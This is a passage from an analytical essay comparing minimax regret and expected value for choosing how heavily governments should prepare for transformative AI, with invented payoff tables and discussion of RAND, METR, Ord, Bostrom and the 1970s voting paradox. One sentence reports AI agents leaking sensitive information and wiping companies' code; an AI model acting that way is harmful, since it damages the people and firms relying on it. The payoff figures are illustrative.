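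If the pause is only a benchmark that no government can reach, moderate and heavy preparation tie with a largest regret of 70, even though their largest regrets in the other three scenarios are 50 and 35 respectively. The advice is also fragile, because moderate preparation would win with a largest regret of 69 if its payoff in the doom scenario were 1 instead of 0. Minimax regret is supposed to prevent a disaster that the options barely affect from settling the choice, but it does so only when the benchmark comes from the available options.

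Econometricians also find ties under minimax regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough doubt about whether a policy helps, infinitely many rules for using the data share the smallest maximum regret, and some recommend different actions from the same evidence. They suggest choosing the rule that least often leaves the decision to chance. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies a problem where this tie-breaker fails. The aim is to improve a chosen quantile of people's outcomes, such as the median, and for some common ways of sampling, every rule is optimal. These include "always treat" and "never treat", and the tie-breaker cannot choose between them because neither uses chance. In the AI example, comparing the second-largest regrets would favour heavy preparation, but in other tables such comparisons would bring back the sensitivity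 to duplicate scenarios.

### When preparation costs the time that is left

Strategies rarely give exactly the same result, even when all of them end in disaster. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a personal essay by a parent who expects AI to end the world, includes a letter in which the parent hopes to give a baby daughter a good childhood, if not a good world. The years before a disaster have value, and slowing AI could make them poorer. Suppose that in the doom scenario full speed has a payoff of 6, because it brings a few years of cheaper goods and better medicine, while moderate preparation has a payoff of 4 and heavy preparation 0. This is a near-futile scenario, with regrets of 0, 2 and 6.

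The spread of payoffs limits how much such a scenario can matter:

**regret of any option in scenario s ≤ best payoff in s − worst payoff in s.**

Here the spread is 6. A scenario can change an option's largest regret only if its spread exceeds the option's largest regret elsewhere, and the smallest of those regrets is 30. The time left would therefore have to be worth a lot to affect the calculation, and even then it would be unlikely to change the advice. Heavy preparation loses at least as much of that time as moderate preparation does, so it could not become the better choice. Full speed could become the better choice only if moderate preparation's regret in the doom scenario exceeded 80 points.

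Expected value has no such limit, because it accounts for how likely doom is. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, full speed has the highest expected payoff once the chance of doom passes about 85 percent. A person that pessimistic has a reason to enjoy the present that minimax regret leaves out. Some people have acted on similar reasoning. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, by a former MIRI employee, reports that MIRI offers its staff no retirement plan. By this account, MIRI originally thought survivors would not need the money, and later thought there would probably be no survivors.

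### Planning for the futures people survive

Survival-weighted planning means choosing mainly by what happens in futures where people are still alive. The same former employee gives the example of selling OpenAI shares with a spouse in 2025, partly because the money would be useful only if they lived to spend it. They thought that if they were still alive in 2040, the shares would probably be worthless. The post also recommends planting trees, including avocados that take about ten years to bear fruit.

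This reasoning is sound when every option is valuable only if people survive. Shares, cash and avocado trees are all worthless after extinction, so ignoring that future doesn't change their ranking. The reasoning goes wrong when one of the options has value today. The writer acknowledges that the value of helping others later grows with the chance that people survive, whereas playing video games is enjoyable either way. Survival-weighting can therefore help a government choose between two safety programmes, but the government still needs the probability of extinction to decide how much present consumption to give up for them.

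The axioms for choosing without probabilities offer limited support for dropping the worst scenarios. Puppe and Schlag compare two options, A1 and A2:

| Payoff | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 20 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 |

Maximin picks A2, giving up 10 points in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. If the only possible payoffs were 0 and 1 in the bad state and 10, 20 and 25 in the good state, a planner could ignore the bad state, apply maximin to the good one and pick A1 without breaking any of Milnor's axioms. The only axiom that compares payoffs across states is the one that lets people swap the states' labels, and it doesn't apply here because a payoff of 20 can't occur in the bad state.

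Puppe and Schlag find the same for the axioms behind minimax regret, even though the rule depends only on differences within each state. In their example, minimax regret itself picks A1, which is never more than 1 point behind the best option, while A2 can be 10 behind.

Ignoring bad states is consistent with the axioms, but so is ignoring the good states and preparing only for the bad ones, so this result is not a reason to do either. The choice also disappears once the payoffs overlap. If a pause could achieve 70 in the doom scenario, that scenario would share a range of payoffs with the others, and only one rule would again satisfy the axioms. A planner who wants to ignore a terrible future must therefore be confident that no possible option could do much better there.

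### Which futures offer the most leverage?

Most futures fall somewhere between futile and easily influenced. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario occurs, separate from the scenario's probability. Minimax regret uses something close to leverage, because an option's regret is how much more the best option would have achieved in that scenario. MacAskill and Taylor want planners to consider probability as well.

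They compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and two ways of making those futures better:

- **Takeover impact** is the reduction in the risk that AI takes over, multiplied by the value of the future if it doesn't.
- **Trajectory impact** is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

Many people think short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger is greater. MacAskill and Taylor reply that longer timelines leave more time to raise money, recruit researchers and build understanding. Taylor also estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 29 percent more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines, and MacAskill estimates 54 percent more. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would then be worth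 as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. They think experienced people who can start work immediately may be able to cut the risk by that much more on short timelines, but funders probably can't. For work on improving the future rather than preventing a takeover, they tentatively favour timelines of more than ten years, when avoiding a takeover is more likely.

Their estimates are shaky. The two differ on the value of the future by a factor of about three to five, depending on the date, although they roughly agree on how the dates compare. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could make 2027 look best. Anyone filling in a payoff table for AI strategy would need similar numbers, and small changes in them could change the benchmarks.

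Survival-weighting can favour either short or long timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney explains that someone who thinks doom is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and may want to focus on those. Someone who thinks doom is very likely should expect most of the futures that go well to have long timelines, and may want to focus on those instead. Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines, partly because switching to long-term plans later is easier than the reverse. A reader replied by suggesting a table that rates the leverage of specific actions as high, medium or low under each timeline. This would help show which actions are useful across many futures, but calculating regret would require numbers.

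### Writing a future off too early

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argues for concentrating on futures that can still go well. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind does best to assume that the card will come and plan for it, since limiting losses only delays defeat. The essay acknowledges that, unlike in a card game, nobody has a list of the outs for AI, and it recommends spending most of the effort on looking for them.

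Several commenters thought that this difference undermined the advice. One said that people will never know all their outs, so a plan built around the known ones may ruin others that nobody has noticed. Another said that one possible out is that the situation is less bad than it looks, and that sensible general play would then beat a desperate gamble. A third warned that people who repeatedly assume away obstacles end up planning for a fantasy. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each 10 percent likely to be true, suits only one future in a thousand.

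Ignoring a doom scenario is also a mistake if it is likely enough for small improvements there to outweigh losses elsewhere. Suppose heavy preparation has a payoff of 1 in the doom scenario because it gives people a slim chance of survival, while the other strategies have 0. If the remaining scenarios are equally likely, heavy preparation has the highest expected payoff once the chance of doom passes about 77 percent. Minimax regret would still recommend moderate preparation, because its regret in the doom scenario is only 1 point.

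A larger mistake can change the minimax-regret advice as well. Suppose the doom scenario turns out to be a very hard version of "safe only with preparation", in which heavy preparation has a payoff of 50, moderate preparation 10 and full speed 0. Moderate preparation's largest regret rises to 40, so heavy preparation wins with a largest regret of 35. If heavy preparation had a payoff of only 40 there, moderate preparation's largest regret would stay at 30 and it would still win. The advisers therefore need to agree only that heavy preparation would not beat moderate preparation by more than 35 points in the doom scenario, not that the scenario is hopeless.

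## How much does a future without transformative AI count against heavy preparation?

Removing the doom scenario doesn't change the minimax-regret advice, but removing the "no transformative AI" scenario does. Heavy preparation's largest regret then falls from 35 to 20, below moderate preparation's 30, so heavy preparation becomes the recommended option. With these payoffs, the case against heavy preparation depends on its regret in a century without transformative AI.

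Call that cost c. It is full speed's payoff in the scenario without transformative AI minus heavy preparation's payoff there. Heavy preparation's regrets in the four scenarios are c, 20, 0 and 0, and moderate preparation's are 5, 10, 30 and 0. Heavy preparation therefore wins if:

**max(c, 20) < 30, which means c < 30.**

The 30 is how far moderate preparation falls short where safety needed more work than it provided. The rule compares the regret from preparing too much in one future with the regret from preparing too little in another, and in this example the two are close. Heavy preparation has a payoff of 15 without transformative AI, so c is 35. It would win if that payoff were above 20, or if moderate preparation's payoff where safety depends on preparation were 44 instead of 50.

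The condition contains no probability, so a government that gives a future without transformative AI a 60 percent chance gets the same advice as one that gives it 1 percent, as long as both include it among their scenarios. Expected value instead weights the loss from heavy preparation in that future by how likely that future is. Suppose doom has a 10 percent chance and the two scenarios where transformative AI can go well are equally likely. Heavy preparation then has the highest expected payoff whenever the chance of no transformative AI is below 22.5 percent.

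### What makes up the cost

Zero stands for disaster on this scale, so the 35-point drop from 50 to 15 means that heavy preparation takes a century of ordinary progress seven-tenths of the way to disaster. Extra spending and slower product launches alone could hardly do that. A figure this high assumes lasting damage, and someone who expects the damage to be temporary should enter a lower one. The breakdown below is invented, and so are its totals.

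| Points lost if transformative AI never arrives | Moderate preparation | Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 2 | 4 |
| Delayed benefits | 2 | 20 |
| Rules that favour incumbents | 2 | 9 |
| Diverted talent | 2 | 8 |
| Useful things left behind | −3 | −6 |
| **Total** | **5** | **35** |

Money is the easiest part to estimate and, in this breakdown, the least important. Even if heavy preparation were free, a future without transformative AI would still count 31 points against it, and moderate preparation would still be the minimax-regret choice.

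Delayed benefits matter much more. In the Import AI essay, Jack Clark lists actions he would regret if powerful AI turned out to be far off. One is making security at AI companies so strict that working there becomes miserable. This would slow technological progress, and the companies might eventually abandon it. Another is legally requiring outsiders to test models before release, which adds friction to development and risks a political backlash. If AI never becomes transformative, though, the delayed products are ordinary ones, which limits the loss. Cutting this entry from 20 points to 14 would lower the total to 29 and make heavy preparation the recommended option.

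By the same reasoning, delay does more harm if AI is transformative and would have been safe anyway, because the benefits it postpones are enormous. The original table gives heavy preparation a regret of only 20 in that scenario, on the assumption that a slow start loses little in the long run. If the figure were above 30, moderate preparation would beat heavy preparation even without the "no transformative AI" column. Anyone who defends heavy preparation by dismissing that column therefore also has to justify the figure of 20.

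Rules can keep doing harm after the fears that prompted them have faded. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear and start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions that cripple defensive uses of existing AI. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball worries that governments could set up the wrong institutions, that AI interests would then capture them, and that better solutions would become harder to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason early rules are likely to miss their target. Nobody knew what form AI's radical effects would take before they appeared, so even people willing to act found it difficult to design the right policies.

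Diverted talent is the hardest part to count. A researcher who spends a career on the safety of systems that nobody ever builds might have worked on medicine instead. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that when regulation discourages research, one cannot count the innovations that nobody pursued. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. If moving an engineer to safety work delays a product, the loss belongs under either talent or delay.

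Clark describes a harm that the breakdown omits. If people dramatise a danger that doesn't appear, policymakers may ignore the next warning. That would be serious if transformative AI arrived late, after the public had stopped listening. If it never arrives, ignoring later warnings about it would do no harm, although the distrust could spread to other subjects.

Some benefits of preparation would remain without transformative AI, and these offset part of what heavy preparation loses. Ball thinks that many measures against catastrophe also make products more reliable and reduce present harms, such as AI-assisted suicide among teenagers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), describes AI agents that have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. It cites a survey in which only one in five firms had a mature way of governing autonomous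 agents. Preventing such accidents is useful even without transformative AI. If the remaining benefits were worth 12 points instead of 6, heavy preparation would lose 29 points. But Jackson's scenarios all assume large benefits from advanced AI, so they support a high figure better in a world of widespread AI than in one where progress fizzles out.

### The asymmetry of costs

A common argument for preparing early is that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing. Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against it in a section of their RAND report.

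If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, safety could fail where the stakes are high, and countries with more coherent strategies could pull ahead. These harms would be vivid, and people would know whom to blame. If it arrives in 2050 instead, governments that began preparing in the 2020s would have built up testing facilities, technical talent and monitoring earlier than needed, but all of these would still be useful.

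The opposing case is that precaution has real drawbacks that are easy to underrate because they are diffuse and slow to appear. Money and attention spent on speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending", because someone can defend every additional measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

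The AI table shows how this happens. The asymmetry holds, since full speed loses 80 points when safety needed preparation and heavy preparation loses at most 35 when it didn't. But this shows only that heavy preparation beats full speed, and moderate preparation beats both. Suppose an adviser proposes maximal preparation, with payoffs of 5, 60, 80 and 0. It achieves no more safety than heavy preparation and has lower payoffs in two scenarios, so no one should choose it. Yet its largest regret is 45, so it would look justified if compared only with doing nothing. It is more useful to compare each level of preparation with the next level down.

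The late-arrival scenario in RAND's comparison is also much more favorable to preparation than a scenario in which transformative AI never arrives. A testing institute that opens in 2028 is early if transformative AI arrives in 2050, but it may never serve its purpose if AI doesn't become transformative this century.

RAND recommends looking for actions that have value across scenarios, while accepting the asymmetry for security and safety. Sarma and colleagues think policies against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building the means of evaluating AI too early. That judgement is about one fairly cheap kind of preparation and doesn't carry over to measures that slow the whole industry.

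### What the "no-regret" lists leave out

Searching for actions with value across scenarios produces lists like Clark's, which also includes investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation. A longer one appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, national security, industry and universities discussed what the government could do without a confident forecast. The Federation drew up six options:

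- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and agree on signs that such capabilities are close;
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems and set safety standards;
- plan and rehearse for emergencies, including a loss of control over an AI system;
- set up trusted channels for AI companies to report incidents and risks;
- create a coordination centre partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center;
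- work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

Participants especially stressed planning exercises, because these let officials practice handling AI-related crises before one happens, whether or not powerful AI is imminent. They doubted that a state-led "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI would work.

Almost everything on this list produces information or coordination, and little of it would slow AI development, so little would be lost by doing it if AI never becomes transformative. But Clark wrote in March 2025 that powerful systems might arrive towards the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that his own "no regret" actions would almost certainly be insufficient in that case.

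In the example, a package of only such measures might have payoffs of 48, 97, 25 and 0. It is within 3 points of the best option if there is no transformative AI or if AI is safe anyway. But if safety depends on preparation, it scores 55 points less than heavy preparation, so its largest regret is nearly twice that of moderate preparation.

### Planning across broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines, because lasting disagreement among well-informed experts should leave everyone with a wide spread of dates. The experts' own forecasts are already wide. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of it arriving by then. He gave a 24 percent chance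 that it would take more than three presidential terms, counting the current one.

Ord argues that governments, universities and civil society should hedge more against an early arrival of transformative AI, because that is when the world would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on an early arrival, at the expense of projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or climbing the ranks of government. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours immediate action, but guesses that someone whose best project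 would take five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

Ord argues from probabilities and doesn't calculate regret. His argument still bears on c, because the projects he wants more of, such as training researchers or founding an institute, would delay few products and don't require anyone to slow AI down today. A heavy programme built mainly from such projects would lose much less in a future without transformative AI than one built from emergency restrictions, although it would also do less if the danger came in 2028.

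Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. That leaves a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a century, and so at least a 10 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If we use 10 percent in the earlier calculation, heavy preparation has an expected payoff 5 points higher than moderate preparation, but minimax regret still recommends moderate preparation when the scenario without transformative AI is included.

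### How believable is the scenario at the end of 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's update puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

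Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) predicted that the time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

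The best support for this scenario comes from surveys of researchers, but their forecasts have not held up well. The 2116 median for the full automation of labour implies that researchers thought it more likely than not to come after this century. But automating every job is a far higher bar than matching the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and the median had been 2164 only a year earlier. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

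AI may also have started to speed up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They also report METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. All the forecasters in the group now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The evidence for the speedup is hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

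Some results point the other way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that by September 2026 AI could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam's ratios imply that the real figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

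These are good reasons to doubt that society will be transformed by 2030, but weaker reasons to expect no transformation by 2100. That would require models to stop improving fairly soon, and existing models to spread so slowly, or prove so limited, that 74 years of using them changed society less than the Industrial Revolution did. War or a collapse in investment could help halt the improvement, and Ord mentions a Chinese invasion of Taiwan cutting off the West's largest source of chips. The scenario is still possible, but it now looks much less likely than the other reasons for delay. Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so unless the government adopts a cutoff for unlikely scenarios, the scenario's column carries as much weight as it would have in 2015.

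### Slow change is a different scenario

Many people who reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent don't expect the future in the "no transformative AI" column either. The best-known statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the position as treating AI like steam power or electricity. On this view, progress may be significant, but it takes longer, and society absorbs it more slowly still. Some who hold this view expect diminishing returns from ever-larger versions of today's systems.

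Steam power drove the Industrial Revolution, so AI that follows its path would eventually count as transformative under the table's definition. Slow change therefore needs its own column, with its own losses. In that future, AI's benefits are large, so delay would lose more than it would if AI fizzled out. But AI is also used everywhere, so accidents are common and ways to prevent them are worth having.

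Jackson's argument fits a future without transformative AI well. He expects "normal accidents", failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, and wants countries to maximize the benefits of AI minus the losses from these accidents. He argues that a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still overtake the winner by handling accidents better over the following years.

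Suppose that full speed has a payoff of 60 under slow change, moderate preparation 70 and heavy preparation 50. Moderate preparation does best because it prevents serious accidents without holding back much useful AI.

| | Regret under slow change | Largest regret if slow change joins the original four scenarios | Largest regret if it replaces "no transformative AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 80 | 80 |
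| Moderate preparation | 0 | **30** | 30 |
| Heavy preparation | 20 | 35 | **20** |

With these payoffs, a sceptic's expectation of slow change isn't enough to rule out heavy preparation, even though moderate preparation is the best option in that scenario. Heavy preparation loses only if its payoff under slow change is below 40, or if the scenario where AI never becomes transformative stays on the list.

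Whether the payoff is that low depends on what heavy preparation restricts. If change is slow, most of the gains come from using good-enough AI across the whole economy, a strategy that participants in the Federation's meeting attributed to China. Limits on training the most advanced models would then lower the payoff relatively little. Rules that made it hard for hospitals, schools and small firms to adopt ordinary systems could lower it by far more than 30 points, and minimax regret would then favor moderate preparation even without the "no transformative AI" column.

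## Can one scenario with enormous stakes decide everything?

So far, no outcome for the three original strategies has been worth more than 100 points. Some people think the stakes are far larger, because a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced AI might last for millions of years. Suppose an adviser adds a scenario in which preparation saves a vast future, with payoffs of 0 for full speed, 50,000 for moderate preparation and 80,000 for heavy preparation. A second adviser objects that safety controls could do lasting harm, because if the agency that polices AI never gives up its powers, humanity might never use the technology for anything important. In that scenario, preparation ruins a vast future, and the payoffs are 90,000, 60,000 and 0, in the same order.

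| Largest regret | Original four scenarios | Adding "preparation saves a vast future" | Adding "preparation ruins a vast future" | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 | 80,000 | **80** | 80,000 |
| Moderate preparation | **30** | 30,000 | 30,000 | **30,000** |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | **35** | 90,000 | 90,000 |

Minimax regret recommends heavy preparation if only the first adviser's scenario is added, full speed if only the second's is, and moderate preparation if both are. The original scenarios barely affect this result, because regret grows in proportion to the payoffs and the rule doesn't weight it by probability. With only the first adviser's scenario added, heavy preparation would lose only if its regret in some other scenario exceeded 30,000.

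Adding a scenario with much smaller stakes can also make heavy preparation win, because it only has to raise moderate preparation's largest regret from 30 to above 35. When the payoffs are enormous, however, no realistic correction to the other columns can reverse the result.

When both vast futures are on the list, the advice depends on their relative size, and nobody can estimate the value of a vast future to within a factor of three. Heavy preparation wins if the payoffs in the future it saves are more than three times as large as those above, and full speed wins if the payoffs in the future that preparation ruins are more than about 2.7 times as large.

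### The dispute over voting

Political scientists argued over a similar problem in the 1970s. One ballot almost never changes the result of a mass election, so the expected gain from voting is too small to justify the time and effort, yet millions of people vote. Ferejohn and Fiorina proposed in *The Paradox of Not Voting* (1974) that voters might be minimising their largest regret.

Suppose an election has two candidates and a coin toss settles ties. Let b be the value to the voter of the preferred candidate winning, and c what the voter gives up by voting. A ballot matters only if it turns a one-vote loss into a tie, or a tie into a win. Either change raises the preferred candidate's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth b/2 to the voter.

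| Regret | The ballot makes no difference | The ballot makes or breaks a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | c | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | b/2 − c |

Voting has the smaller maximum regret when c is less than b/2 − c, which gives the condition:

**Vote if b > 4c.**

Under minimax regret, someone for whom voting costs $20 should vote if the right result is worth more than $80 to them, however many other people vote. Under expected value, the same person should vote only if p × b/2 > c, where p is the chance that their ballot matters, b is the value of the right result and c is the cost of voting. If p is one in a million, the right result has to be worth more than two million times the cost. *Voting with two alternatives* (Osborne, 2025) draws the same contrast for whole electorates. In a large population, few people vote if they maximise expected payoffs, but turnout can be high if they minimise their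 worst regret.

The critics thought the rule explained too much. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that most American states allow write-in votes, and that he was his own favourite candidate for president. By the logic of minimax regret, he should always vote and write in his own name, and so should everyone else who would like to be president.

Beck (1975), in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret*, objected that voters are not ignorant of the probabilities. They may not be able to calculate the chance of deciding an election, but they know it is "at most minuscule". Beck also gave the example of crossing the street to buy a newspaper. You might be killed, and the regret of being killed is far greater than the regret of going without a newspaper, so someone who followed minimax regret would never cross. Mayer and Good (1975), in *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?*, similarly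 held that voters can form rough probabilities, so a rule designed for ignorance is the wrong one.

Ferejohn and Fiorina replied in *Closeness Counts Only in Horseshoes and Dancing* (1975). They wrote that they already knew the examples about crossing streets but did not find them telling, because they aimed to describe how people vote, not to advise them. They thought data should settle a descriptive question, so they took surveys of American presidential elections and separated respondents by whether they expected a close race and whether they cared which party won. If voters maximise expected value, those who expect a close race should vote more often. If they minimise regret, closeness should make no difference, and the paper concluded that it made none.

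The test has a weakness because its survey question assumes knowledge that the theory says voters lack or ignore. Anyone who can say how close the race looks has some idea of the probabilities. *An Empirical Examination of the Minimax Hypothesis (1989)* used a later survey that asked about regret more directly. It found that over a third of respondents sometimes worried that their candidate might lose if they stayed at home, and that these people were more likely to say they had voted in 1984. But people can worry about a result without using a decision rule, and some people who say they voted did not.

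### What the voting case implies for AI

Ferejohn and Fiorina's reply does not help anyone who recommends an AI strategy, because a recommendation is advice. The objections about streets and newspapers therefore apply in full.

Suppose a safety measure lowers the payoff by c points in every scenario and prevents a loss of g points in just one. The largest regret is c from adopting it and g − c from rejecting it, so minimax regret recommends the measure whenever g is more than twice c, however unlikely that one scenario is. If g is 80,000, it would recommend giving up as much as 40,000 points, which is hundreds of times the value of everything in the original table.

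Beck's objection about known probabilities is weaker for AI. Everyone agrees that a single ballot is very unlikely to decide a national election, but estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, and even a sceptic's half a percent is far higher than the chance that one vote decides an election. Hardly anyone has estimated the chance that safety controls ruin a vast future, which may or may not be much smaller than the chance of an AI catastrophe. A rule that treats both scenarios alike ignores information if somebody knows which is more likely, but perhaps not otherwise.

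### Two arguments from the philosopher Nick Bostrom

The best-known reason for entering very large payoffs is the value of the long-term future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years at a steady level of value. A delay of ten million years would lose about 1 percent of that value, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. On this view, a few decades of caution would lose almost none of that value.

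Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives an argument that points the other way by counting only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching immediately beats never launching when:

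**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.**

The threshold falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and about nine years when it starts at 50 percent. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he originally planned to include an analysis covering future generations but might never complete it, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement.

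Those assumptions are enough for a small regret table with two scenarios. In the first, superintelligence is already safe to launch. In the second, it becomes safe only after ten more years of work. With a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, someone who waits ten years for a safe launch can expect about 1,099 more years of life.

| Expected years of life | Already safe | Safe only after ten years | Largest regret |
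|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 1,099 |
| Wait ten years | 1,099 | 1,099 | **301** |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Minimax regret recommends waiting, and would for any required delay up to about 29 years. Expected value recommends launching now if the chance that the extra ten years are needed is below about 21 percent. So even on an account that stresses the deaths caused by delay, minimax regret is fairly cautious, because it ignores the probability that caution is necessary.

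Bostrom also finds that making life after superintelligence 1,000 or 10,000 times better would barely change the best launch date. Once the prize is large enough, its exact size cancels out, and the best date depends on the chance of reaching it. Likewise, in the small table, an unlimited prize would shorten the longest acceptable delay only from 29 years to 28. Large payoffs distort minimax regret only when the prize is at stake in some scenarios but not others.

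Applying this to the AI strategies changes the result. If a safe transition leads to a vast future, it presumably does so whether or not safety took special effort, so the columns for both cases should be multiplied by 1,000. The largest regret is then 80,000 for full speed, 30,000 for moderate preparation and 20,000 for heavy preparation. Minimax regret now recommends heavy preparation, and the future without transformative AI, which previously ruled it out, no longer affects the choice.

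The only remaining objection to heavy preparation is its regret of 20,000 where AI would have been safe anyway, and Bostrom's two arguments imply different values for it. If future generations count, a delay of some years loses a negligible share of a vast future, so the regret should be close to zero. If only existing people count, a ten-year delay loses about 21 percent of their expected years of life, close to the 20 percent in the table. A delay of more than about 15 years would lose over 30 percent, and minimax regret would again favor moderate preparation.

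### "Cost-justified" at almost any price

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock use the large stakes of AI to argue for almost unlimited public spending on the government's capacity to regulate it. They write that even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, a 5 percent chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

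For that to be true, the effect would have to be worth at least 20,000 times the cost. The size of the whole transition doesn't guarantee this, because a measure should get credit only for the difference it makes. A small improvement to something enormous may be worth 20,000 times its cost, or only twice its cost. A measure with a 5 percent chance of success breaks even when success is worth 20 times the cost. The money could also pay for a better safety measure. RAND's warning that such reasoning can justify almost any precautionary spending also applies here.

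Winter and Bullock make one exception, for measures that slow innovation. They are not convinced that the risks of transformative AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a richer society might spend more on avoiding catastrophe. They therefore accept that both vast futures belong in the AI table. Their proposals to hire experts and gather information should do little harm in either future, but a government that accepted only the first half of their argument could use it to defend much heavier measures.

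If "infinite" is taken literally and every strategy falls infinitely far short in at least one scenario, all of them have the same largest regret, so minimax regret cannot choose between them.

### How expected value handles the same scenarios

A very unlikely future with enormous stakes can also decide which option has the highest expected value. Suppose the four original scenarios are equally likely relative to one another. Adding the future that preparation saves makes heavy preparation the best choice once that future's probability passes about one in 12,000. If the added future is instead the one that preparation ruins, full speed becomes the best choice once its probability passes about one in 3,400. If the payoffs in these added futures were 1,000 times larger, much smaller probabilities would be enough.

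Below those thresholds, though, the ordinary scenarios determine the choice. At a probability of one in a million, the future that preparation saves adds only 0.03 points in heavy preparation's favor, too little to overcome moderate preparation's 2.5-point advantage in the other scenarios. Using expected value can therefore give a far-fetched scenario almost no weight without deleting it, provided its payoffs have not been inflated to offset its low probability.

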